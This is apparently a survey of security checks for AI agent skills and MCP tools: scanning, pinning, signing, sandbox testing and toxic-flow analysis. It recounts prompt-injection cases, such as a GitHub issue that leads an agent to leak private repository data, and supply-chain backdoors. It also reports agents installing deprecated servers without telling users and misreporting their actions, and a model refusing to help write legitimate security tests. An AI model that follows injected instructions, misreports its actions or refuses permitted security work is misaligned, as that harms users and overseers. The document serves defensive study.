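The same backup instruction could instead appear in the SKILL.md of a skill with no script or dependencies. If SkillSpector recognised it as an instruction to send data out, it would report one high-severity finding and give the skill a score of 25. The recommendation would change from "do not install" to "caution", even though the agent might upload the same files. The multiplier is consistent with the study's finding that SkillScan flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. Skills with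 scripts were therefore flagged about 1.7 times as often. NVIDIA describes them as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The published scoring rules may be incomplete. A sample report in NVIDIA's documentation gives a score of 78 to a skill with two high-severity findings and a script, but the published rules give (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65. The sample also rates one finding as high severity, while the list of patterns rates it as medium. Users are better off reading the individual findings than relying on small differences in the score.

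### From upload to verdict on ClawHub

Under the arrangement OpenClaw announced in February 2026, ClawHub packs a new skill's files into a ZIP in a standard way, so identical files always produce the same ZIP. It then computes a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of the ZIP, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If Code Insight has already analysed the same ZIP, ClawHub gets the verdict immediately. Otherwise, it uploads the ZIP for a new analysis.

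Code Insight uses Google's Gemini model to analyse SKILL.md first, then any scripts or other files it refers to. It then summarises the skill's security-related behaviour, such as whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data or contains instructions that could lead the agent to do something unsafe.

At first, ClawHub used this verdict to approve benign skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also promised to rescan every active skill daily. A rescan can change the verdict on a skill whose files haven't changed, for example if VirusTotal has since identified one of them as malicious. OpenClaw acknowledged that a carefully worded prompt injection could still get through, and told users that a clean scan didn't mean a skill was safe.

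ClawHub has since given the final decision to its own system, ClawScan. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes the process as it stood in May 2026. The team was therefore writing about its own products. Each skill goes through VirusTotal, SkillSpector and static rules that look for things such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. ClawScan weighs the results, which often conflict, together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. A language model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

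*OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the addition on 3 June. ClawHub also began publishing a Skill Card with every skill. According to OpenClaw, the card shows who published the skill, what it can do, where it came from and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies these details itself instead of copying the publisher's description.

OpenClaw's *Security audits*, part of ClawHub's documentation, adds Tencent's A.I.G to the list of scanners. VirusTotal once decided whether people could download a skill, but the page now describes VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that doesn't replace ClawHub's own analysis. The page also describes the static findings as internal context that can't block an installation.

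ClawScan mainly tests whether a skill's contents match what users would reasonably expect from its name, summary and requested permissions. OpenClaw explains that powerful behaviour is not automatically bad, since many useful skills need to use credentials or run commands. In one case from Koc and colleagues, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum score of 100, but ClawScan judged it clean because the skill discloses what it does.

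A scanner can flag a skill because its documentation doesn't match its code, even when nothing in the skill resembles malware. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) records a "suspicious" verdict on a skill presented as a security scanner. The documentation advertised VirusTotal checks and asked for an API key, but the code only searched local files for patterns, and its whitelist included the skill itself. ClawScan also gave a "suspicious" verdict to a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, because it contained ways to send commands that the documentation didn't properly disclose.

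Some "malicious" verdicts are policy decisions. For example, one skill openly offered to get a browser past CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. It might not harm the person who installs it, but ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it.

On 31 May 2026, ClawScan's verdicts were clean for 61.9% of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, suspicious for 37.8% and malicious for 0.3% (206 skills). The team did not publish human labels to check these verdicts against. The malicious share isn't comparable with the 12% that Koi found in February, because Koi counted skills before systematic screening began and ClawHub has presumably removed many malicious skills since.

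ClawHub also plans to sign each approved skill cryptographically as the final step of its process, but Koc and colleagues described signing as not yet implemented. A signature could let users confirm that their copy is the one ClawHub reviewed. ClawHub's ClawScan does not run skills to test them, according to a review published in May by ClawHub (2026).

### Instruction files and hooks

Agents also take instructions from files that belong to a user or project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and many other agents use AGENTS.md in the same way. OpenClaw also has SOUL.md, which contains rules about the agent's personality and identity. Some agents support hooks, actions that run automatically at set moments, such as just before a tool call.

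A harmful line in one of these files can affect everything the agent does afterwards. VirusTotal describes a skill called "devinism", presented as a harmless experiment in spreading ideas between agents. Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md that may remain after the skill is deleted. An attacker might not need a skill. The Hacker News reported an attack in which OpenClaw summarised a web page containing a prompt injection and then added the attacker's instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, another file that can guide its later behaviour. A marketplace scan couldn't have caught this, because the change happened on the user's machine.

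Scanners can check these files and hooks with the methods they use on skills. SkillSpector rates a skill that changes its own code or configuration as a critical finding, so it may catch some of these changes before installation. Checking the files afterwards raises a privacy problem, since they may contain confidential details about a project. VT-sentinel, a community plugin for OpenClaw that VirusTotal described in April 2026, therefore looks up only the hashes of instruction files by default instead of uploading their text. But a hash lookup matches only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has seen before, so a personal instruction file with one malicious line added is unlikely to match.

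VirusTotal recommends making instruction files read-only by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing every edit as carefully as a code change. A user who compares CLAUDE.md with yesterday's copy can spot an added line even if no scanner flags its wording.

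## Verifying that a tool is unchanged and who controls it

Comparing a new copy with an old one works for tool definitions as well as instruction files. It is well suited to defending against a rug pull, because software can detect a changed description without interpreting it. But the comparison doesn't show whether the original was safe or who controls the tool.

### How tool pinning works

Tool pinning relies on the same kind of hash that ClawHub uses to recognise identical skills. Changing even one character of a text produces a different hash. Two texts could share a hash in theory, but nobody knows a practical way to create two that do with a modern method such as SHA-256.

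Suppose the currency converter's description was harmless when the user installed it. Pinning would then take four steps:

1. When the user approves the converter, the pinning software puts its name, description and input schema into a standard format and computes a hash of the result.
2. The software saves the hash along with the name of the server.
3. Each time the host connects to the server, the software requests the definition again and computes a new hash in the same way.
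4. If the hashes match, the user can carry on using the tool. If they differ, the software alerts the user and may block the tool until the user approves the new definition.

The standard format prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order.

A pinning program called mcpseal hashes every tool on the user's servers, saves the hashes in a file and routes the servers through a proxy. If a tool changes, the user can compare its old and new descriptions, then approve or block it. The user can also block a tool whose hash still matches, which is useful if the original turns out to have been malicious.

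Correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same alert as adding a demand for passwords, so a person or an LLM judge still has to read the new text.

The reliability of a check also depends on what the software hashes and when. An example in AI Tool Guard's *mcp drift detection* stores a hash of each tool's schema to compare at startup or on a schedule. A hash of the input schema alone would miss a malicious sentence added to the tool's main description. An on-demand scan such as MCP-Scan's would miss a description that a developer changed and then restored between two scans. Checking at every connection leaves less time for undetected changes, though a server can also change its tools during a session.

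### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves, for practical purposes, that the definition is identical to the one the user approved, but not that the approved definition was safe. If the converter's description contained a demand for the user's passwords from the start, the hash would match at every connection and the attack would continue. Pinning therefore needs a scan or careful reading of the definition before the first approval.

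The hash also doesn't cover the code behind the definition. The converter's developer could leave the description unchanged but alter the program to record each conversion, or to put instructions for the model in its results. The hash can't cover those results either, because they change from one call to the next.

Skills are easier to verify because a hash of the whole folder covers the scripts as well as the instructions. The hash doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later.

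### Pinning the code of a local server

If a server runs on the user's machine, software can check its code too. The scanner eyebrow records the exact version and hash of a server from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. For a server from a Git repository, it records the commit, which identifies one saved state of the source code. mcpguards' *mcp lock* also records versions and hashes for npm packages, and can write the version into the host's configuration so the host doesn't fetch a newer one.

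Pinning an MCP server to one version doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found this problem on a workstation in the company's lab. One server's configuration specified a single release and never changed, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

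The cause was uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. The project had a lock file listing the exact version and hash of each dependency, but uvx didn't use it. It chose versions of about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. If the server's tool definitions stayed the same throughout, tool pinning would have raised no alert.

Help Net Security reported no sign that these updates were malicious, but the workstation's MCP servers had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Attackers sometimes hijack a popular package for only minutes or hours, so each rebuild risks downloading a bad release. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI infected packages with MCP-related names and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

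The problem also occurred outside Corelight's lab. Users in the Lean community (2025), which develops software for checking mathematical proofs, had to repair an MCP server after uvx automatically updated its dependencies. Lagermann also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and his own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or each time someone installed the server or built an image of it. The 35 weren't a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general.

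Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their package lists always matched those from installation day.

Freezing a server also keeps any flaws it already has. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected server the next morning, which few individual users are likely to do.

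### Why remote servers are harder to verify

A remote server sends the user a tool's definition but not its code. If the converter ran on its developer's computer, the developer could change the program without changing the definition, so the hash would stay the same. As with a repository scan, any published source code might not match what the developer runs.

For a remote address, eyebrow can pin the certificate that the server uses to prove its identity. A new certificate may mean that someone else has taken over the address, or it may be a routine renewal. The code can also change while the certificate stays the same. A stranger can take over an address if its owner lets the domain name expire. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that more than 2% of 5,095 server hostnames examined by the security company OX no longer led anywhere, and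 that some were for sale. A buyer could receive connections from agents still configured to use the hostname.

OX later analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, covering npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reported the results but not how OX decided which components to flag, so it is hard to judge how many flagged items were really malicious. The percentages for MCP servers also describe different groups:

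| Finding for MCP servers | Share | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged servers |
| Ran code during installation or import | 16% | Flagged servers |
| Had a source owner OX could find | 70% | Unclear: all servers studied or only flagged ones |
| Ran on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | Unclear: all servers studied or only flagged ones |
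| Were malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Probably flagged or malicious servers |

The article gives the 82% as a share of MCP servers. Taken literally, this would mean that most MCP servers are malicious, which is hard to believe and doesn't fit the article's references to a flagged subset.

OX found a source owner for 93% of npm packages, a higher share than for MCP servers, so users of MCP servers more often have nobody to hold responsible. OX also says that outsiders cannot independently verify the code running on publishers' own infrastructure, which is the difficulty with the remote converter.

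The 82% matters most for tool pinning, which would have raised no alert for a server that was malicious from the start because there was never a clean version to compare it with. However, the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published. Some servers could have turned malicious before July, so the share that were malicious from the start may be lower than 82%.

### When the publisher's name is genuine

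The simplest publisher check is whether the name on a package belongs to the right company. This would have exposed a fake Claude Code package, published by "chatgptclaude_club", that researchers found on npm in October 2025. According to MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025), the package contained the real program plus three extra files that intercepted its traffic. The package's page linked to Anthropic's real source code, which was possible because npm doesn't verify the repository that a publisher enters. Pluto Security described a similar campaign on Open VSX, a catalogue of extensions for code editors, where unrelated accounts published copies of real extensions.

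A tool can have the expected name and still be controlled by the wrong person. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes editors that recommended extensions whose publisher names nobody had registered on Open VSX. Koi registered the names and uploaded harmless placeholders. More than 500 people installed the placeholder for a PostgreSQL database extension, even though Koi had described it as a placeholder.

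Checking the publisher name would not have stopped an attack on 29 October 2026. Cursor's *Security notice* confirms that the company's extension marketplace offered a maliciously modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected. It also said that it had no evidence of a problem with the official distribution and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version.

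Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reports that his security company, Phorion, found code that someone had inserted at the start of the extension's main file. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. Cursor said that errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights would have prevented this on most machines, but the code still installed the attacker's SSH key and sent out information about the computer. Removing the extension could leave parts of the attack behind.

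OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that everything else in the package matched the normal version. The listing gave the right name and publisher, and the extension presumably still worked. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real" (*Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, 2026).

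Early reports disagreed about where the file came from. OpenSourceMalware said its copy was from Open VSX, which Sharma disputed. Menow's *Claude Code* reports that Phorion later corrected its report to name Cursor's marketplace and include a second malicious version. Microsoft, which also analysed the extension, said it had confirmed with Anthropic that Anthropic's systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor changed its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which is consistent with a break-in there but doesn't prove one.

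Pinning would have given little protection to someone who accepted the update. Every new version of an extension has a new hash, so the alert would have looked like the alert for any other release. Waiting a day before installing might have worked better, because the malicious version was available for only 11 hours. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review period before installing newly published packages, with a faster route for urgent security fixes.

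### What signing and registry checks would add

A digital signature can show that a package is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the package and signs the hash with a private key. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must get from a trustworthy source. The check fails if anyone has altered the package since the publisher signed it.

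If Cursor's editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic, it would have detected the modified extension, unless the attacker had Anthropic's key. A signature from the marketplace would have offered less protection, because an attacker who can replace a marketplace's files may also be able to use its signing key. ClawHub's proposed signatures would come from the marketplace, so they wouldn't confirm who wrote a skill.

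A build system can sign a provenance record, called an attestation, of the source code and process that produced a package. A reviewer who reads the source then has good reason to believe that the package came from it. An attestation would also have made it much harder to pass off the fake npm package's link to Anthropic's repository as genuine. In a sample report from mcpguards, one of three npm servers has no attestation, so a user who insisted on attestations would have to give up some servers.

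Registries can check a publisher's identity before listing its tools. For example, a registry could ask the publisher to put a code on its official website or log in through its company's GitHub account. This would stop a stranger from claiming a well-known name, as long as the registry also reserved names that their owners hadn't registered yet. Many catalogues may lack such checks, since OX Security says 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review.

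An identity check made at registration doesn't help if someone later steals the account. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed a small number of publishing tokens, credentials that could let a stranger publish or modify extensions. A separate signing key would help here if the publisher kept it somewhere safer than the token.

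Signatures and identity checks also don't show that a publisher is honest. The currency converter's developer could register under a real name and sign the poisoned description. Users would know whom to blame and could avoid the developer's other tools, but the agent would still read the malicious instruction. Signing a remote server's tool definition wouldn't make the server's code any easier to verify.

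### Genuine servers that nobody maintains

A server can come from its real publisher, match its hash and still be a bad choice because nobody fixes its flaws. Coding agents sometimes choose such servers themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow Labs, part of a security company, examined records of real coding sessions. When a developer asked for a GitHub server, an agent installed an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains.

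Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server (one its developers have told people to stop using), so its figures don't show how often agents choose such servers overall. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have supplied the name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. A plausible explanation for agents suggesting old tools, given in Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), is that training data contains far more material about an established tool than about its replacement.

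Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the old reference servers. The worst could let a prompt injection run commands on the user's computer through a server meant only for controlling a browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. Even so, npm had recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025.

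Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent checked npm, received a notice that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow Labs suggests that applications running agents refuse deprecated servers or at least warn about them. Until they do, a company can check npm's deprecation notices before approving a server and give its developers the exact package name to install.

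## Testing tools by running them

A tester can find out what a tool does when an agent calls it by running the tool and recording its behaviour. This method, known as dynamic analysis, can reveal behaviour that hashes, signatures and publisher checks don't show. Security companies have long studied suspicious programs this way, usually in a sandbox to contain any damage.

### What a test run can reveal

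Suppose the currency converter runs on the user's own machine and its description is harmless. A tester installs it in a sandbox, uses it to convert 200 euros into yen, and records the requests it makes to the operating system. A legitimate converter might read its own settings file and contact one exchange-rate service. If it also opens the folder of SSH keys, starts a second program or sends data to an unknown address, the records will show this, even if the code was too complicated for a scanner to analyse.

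The tester can also read the converter's reply, which doesn't exist until someone calls the tool. The reply might contain the right figure followed by an instruction to the model, which a scan of the tool's description would miss.

Whether a behaviour is suspicious can depend on the tool. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes MCP-FSD, a system that infers which files each tool should be able to use, then runs the server to see whether a request can make a tool access any others. The testers plant fake credentials, so they can detect a leak without exposing real ones.

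Calling the converter directly would not expose the attack in its original, poisoned description, because in that attack the agent takes the passwords and the converter's own code does nothing unusual. To observe the theft, the tester would also have to put an agent, a file reader and a password file in the sandbox.

### Calling a server's tools directly

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit that can examine an MCP server by reading its code or by running it. To run a server, the toolkit starts it in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. A fuzzer, a program that sends unusual inputs to provoke faults, then calls the server's tools with values typical of attacks. Meanwhile, a monitor records the commands the server runs, the files it opens and the connections it makes.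 The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for observing programs from inside the operating system's core. The toolkit uses these records to work out what the server can do, give it a risk score out of 100 and suggest restrictions, such as read-only access to files.

Huang and colleagues tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers, both by reading their code and by running them in a sandbox. Running the servers flagged all nine, while reading the code flagged only the two written in Python. The other seven were written in JavaScript, which the toolkit's code scanner doesn't support. The test therefore shows that a sandbox works with any programming language, but it provides little evidence about whether running a server reveals more than scanning its code with a tool that supports its language.

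The scores are also hard to interpret. Five servers with different flaws, including outdated packages, a misleading name and prompt injection, all scored 60.7. Outdated packages don't necessarily change how a server behaves, so the score may reflect something the five servers had in common, such as the way they start. Safe servers might have received a similar score, but the test didn't include any.

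### Probing servers on the public internet

Testers can also call tools on remote servers, whose code they usually can't inspect. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of such servers. A search program collected candidate addresses from 11 sources, including package catalogues and public records of website certificates, then tried to open an MCP session at each. It confirmed 640 servers over four runs, and a second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them.

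Many of Corvus's checks compare two responses. To look for a rug pull, Corvus requests the list of tools twice, with a 30-second wait or a tool call in between, and checks whether any definition has changed. To find out whether a tool can reach the server's private network, it asks the tool to fetch an address there and times the reply. One server took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, which suggested that it had tried to connect.

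Padilla manually reviewed Corvus's highest-confidence findings and filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public when the paper was written. Corvus recorded signs of tool poisoning on 47 servers and of command injection on 38, but these unreviewed counts are less reliable because Padilla has not yet measured the accuracy of the individual checks. Padilla did the manual review alone, so nobody else has confirmed the results.

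In the survey, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting access to online services. Some of these servers may have required a password-like token or key instead. The survey also excluded servers that didn't respond without a login, so the figure probably overstates the problem among MCP servers in general. In the only run for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools.

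Three days after that run, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) were no longer reachable. A server that disappears may return at another address with the same flaw, and a user who looks up the new address won't find the old test result.

### Confirming a flaw through an agent

A flaw in a server's code may be hard to exploit through an agent, because the agent chooses which tool to call and what to send it. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, present a system that looks for flaws and then checks whether an agent can trigger them. It covers three kinds of flaw, in which a tool's argument can run an unintended command, reach files outside the permitted folder, or make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice. The process has five steps:

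1. VIPER-MCP reads the server's source code and traces each tool's arguments to see whether they can reach a dangerous function without passing a safety check.
2. It works out which tool contains the vulnerable code.
3. A language model writes four differently worded requests that might lead an agent to call that tool with a test value.
4. An agent connected to the running server receives each request, and a monitor records whether the test value reaches the dangerous function.
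5. The system scores the attempts, revises a promising one and tries again.

Repeated attempts help because agents often correct unusual values before passing them to a tool, so the first request may fail even when the flaw is real. Sun and colleagues' system triggered flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers when it used scores to choose which attempt to revise, but in 77 when it chose at random.

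VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 code repositories, counting only those that produced an observable effect. By the time of the paper, 67 had received an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MCPInspect had flagged 833 servers by reading their code, but the two studies used different collections of servers and looked for different flaws, so VIPER-MCP's lower count doesn't mean that most of MCPInspect's findings were false alarms.

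Sun and colleagues then compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had checked for the same kinds of flaw:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers detected | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

VIPER-MCP had an advantage because it had originally found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. The other 63 had flaws that were already public. According to the paper, all ten of VIPER-MCP's misses involved kinds of flaw it doesn't look for, so they were presumably among these 63. If so, it detected 53 of the 63, or 84%, which is a fairer estimate of its recall than the 92% for the whole set.

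The test was also a poor match for Cisco's scanner, which used an LLM judge to assess tools' descriptions and other metadata, not their code. The judge sometimes wrongly flagged powerful tools as unsafe. MCPSafetyScanner runs servers but doesn't read their code first, so it often failed to reach the vulnerable part. A test on poisoned descriptions could have produced a very different ranking, since VIPER-MCP isn't built to find them.

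### Following marked data through a skill

To test a skill, the tester has to give it to an agent and observe what the agent does. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce SkillDetonate, which runs a skill with an agent in a sandbox and classifies the skill as malicious or safe.

If the malicious weather skill from ClawHub led the agent to open a credentials file in SkillDetonate's sandbox, the agent would receive a marker such as "#data1" instead of the file's contents. If the model later included "#data1" in a command, SkillDetonate could trace the data to that file without examining the model's internals.

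A script might make the marker unrecognisable by compressing or encrypting it, so SkillDetonate also tracks which programs have read marked data and treats everything they write afterwards as marked. It reports a leak if marked data goes to an internet address that isn't on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources, which could catch a ClawHavoc skill if the agent followed its instructions to install malware.

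Some skills write new instruction files while they run. SkillDetonate detects these files and gives them to the same agent, so the test covers them too.

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a set of 150 artificial malicious skills, along with 50 harmless ones. It detected 98% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged one of the harmless ones (2%). Its average detection rate across the original skills and two disguised versions of each was 96.7%, with the same false positive rate. When SkillDetonate did not track marked data, its average false positive rate rose to 16%, because it could no longer distinguish a skill that stole a private file from one that read the file and used the internet for something else.

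SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of 622 real malicious skills in their original form and 87.3% on average across the three versions. The team excluded another 81 skills from the collection of 703 because it couldn't reproduce their harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have detected about 78% of all 703 in their original form. The team didn't test it on harmless skills from a real marketplace, where the false positive rate could be higher than on the 50 test skills.

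Cisco's skill scanner, which reads files without running them, detected 98.6% of the same real skills in their original form, more than SkillDetonate did, but only 64% of SkillJect's original skills. Its detection rates fell sharply when Ji and colleagues disguised the skills, while SkillDetonate's changed little. Reading the files may be more effective for undisguised malware and use fewer resources.

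Even a complete record of a skill's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether the skill is malicious. The verdict on the presentation skill that uploads backups, for example, would depend on which files and addresses someone had listed in SkillDetonate's settings.

For the study *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), researchers selected 4,287 suspicious skills from a collection of 98,380 and ran them in a sandbox. They recorded at least one warning sign in 762 of them, but manual review confirmed only 157 as malicious. Most of the other flagged skills were legitimate programs with security-related functions, such as password managers and security testing tools.

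### What a test run can miss

A malicious currency converter might work normally until someone converts more than a million euros, or until a date next year, so a short test with small amounts would find nothing wrong. A tool might also do harm only when it has access to an account with a particular service. Testers are reluctant to give untrusted code real credentials, but fake ones may not get it far enough to reveal the harm. Some malicious software also tries to detect a sandbox and behave harmlessly inside it.

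The real skills that SkillDetonate missed were mostly ones where the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Others needed a website, key or account that wasn't available, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute time limit.

A cautious model can make a dangerous skill look safe in a test. Someone who later uses the skill with a more obedient model may still have their passwords stolen. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues that safety depends on the combination of model, agent software and environment, so inspecting the skill's files can't establish it. A sandbox can test one combination at a time, but a clean result may not apply to others.

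The results also depend on which models run the test. Sun and colleagues repeated their test on the 130 vulnerable servers with different models. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests and scored the attempts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model acted as the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did both tasks instead, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two, because Haiku refused to help write the tests. A user who saw only the Haiku result might have concluded that almost all the servers were safe.

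One way to avoid this mistake is to report that a test was inconclusive. The system in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) does so when the agent refuses, the run times out or the suspicious part of the skill never runs. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) takes another precaution by treating the agent's account of its actions as separate evidence from what the monitors recorded. An agent may claim that it refused to send a file when the network records show otherwise.

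Testers can also make harmful behaviour more likely to appear. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) presents a method that identifies the risky parts of a skill, then creates tasks and files to exercise them. For a skill that organises files, it might put a fake credentials file in the folder and ask the agent to tidy up. On 20 malicious skills that their creators repeatedly rewrote to avoid detection, the method caught 19 or 20 in every round. The result is encouraging, but the set was small, and a tester still has to guess what might trigger the behaviour.

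### The cost of running every tool

SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for Cisco's scanner. At that rate, testing the 67,453 ClawHub skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset one after another would take about four months and 950 million tokens. A marketplace could finish sooner by running many tests at once, but it would have to repeat them for new versions, and testing each skill with several models would multiply the number of tests.

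VIPER-MCP is slower, averaging about 15 minutes per server on a random sample of 500. It spent most of that time on the tests with an agent. At that speed, a single machine would take about 14 months to check all 39,884 repositories.

mcp-sec-audit's sandbox runs only on Linux, and the user has to build the container image by hand. It also needs privileged containers, which is a concern for a program that runs untrusted code because they have much more access to the host computer than ordinary ones.

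Permiso, a security company now part of Okta, offers a sandbox testing service called SandyClaw. According to Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw*, the user uploads a skill, chooses a model and supplies a test prompt, and SandyClaw records what the agent does, including its file access and encrypted network traffic. Permiso claims that SandyClaw observes everything the skill does. Even if this is true, the test can reveal harmful behaviour only if the user's prompt triggers it.

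ClawHub relies on reading skills instead of running them. OpenClaw says ClawHub currently rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because Tencent's A.I.G can't inspect them. A sandbox could run such files without reading them.

Glama, a registry of MCP servers, says it builds every open-source server it lists and runs each one in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that it discards afterwards. While the server runs, Glama requests its definitions and watches for behaviour such as reading SSH keys or contacting unexpected addresses. It repeats the process whenever the code changes and reports more than a million scans in 12 months.

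This should help detect servers that attack as soon as they start. However, Glama says it requests the lists of tools but doesn't mention calling them, so a converter that stole files only during a conversion might pass. Glama's description of the process also doesn't include detection or false positive rates.

Glama connects to remote servers with test credentials from the maintainer and checks on each visit whether the tool definitions have changed. Using test credentials protects real users' data, but a dishonest maintainer would know which account was Glama's and could make the server behave differently for everyone else.

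## Finding dangerous combinations of tools

Testing each tool separately can miss dangers that arise when an agent uses several together. Suppose the office assistant can now send email as well as read it. Its email reader, file reader and email sender could each pass every check, because none of them does anything wrong by itself. But a stranger could email the assistant instructions to open a private file and send back the contents, and the three tools together would let the assistant comply.

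### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

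Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. A tool can also have more than one capability. The email reader gives the office assistant access to both strangers' text and the user's own messages, so it needs only the email sender as well to have the full trifecta.

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found such attacks since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. But when users combine tools from different suppliers through MCP, no single vendor controls the whole set, so Willison advises users to avoid the dangerous combination themselves.

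### How trusted tools leaked private data

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the problem on 26 May, three weeks before Willison's essay. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, which had access to the account through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the public repository's issues.

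The agent read the issue, gathered information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Nobody had poisoned a tool, and the server did what GitHub designed it to do, so checks of its description, hash and publisher would have found nothing wrong. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. Willison wrote about the demonstration the same day and was already calling the combination a lethal trifecta.

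DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that the user could have prevented the leak by checking each action before approving it. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking actions. The demonstration used an account set up for the purpose and doesn't include a success rate, so it shows that such a leak is possible but not how likely it is.

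*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) found that signing and pinning tools doesn't stop an agent from passing on what those tools return. The agent forwarded protected data in 3 of 15 runs with a harmless release of the tool, and in all 6 runs of two attacks in which the tool itself disclosed nothing.

### How toxic flow analysis works

Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of Snyk, released a preview of toxic flow analysis in MCP-Scan on 29 July. A toxic flow is a combination of tools that lets untrusted content cause private data to leave or another harmful action to happen. To find flows that leak data, the analysis takes four steps:

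1. The scanner lists the tools from all the agent's servers.
2. It labels each tool as a source of untrusted content, a reader of private data or a "public sink", which can send information to an attacker or publish it. A tool can have several labels or none.
3. It builds a graph of the orders in which the agent could use the tools, then looks for paths that join all three labels.
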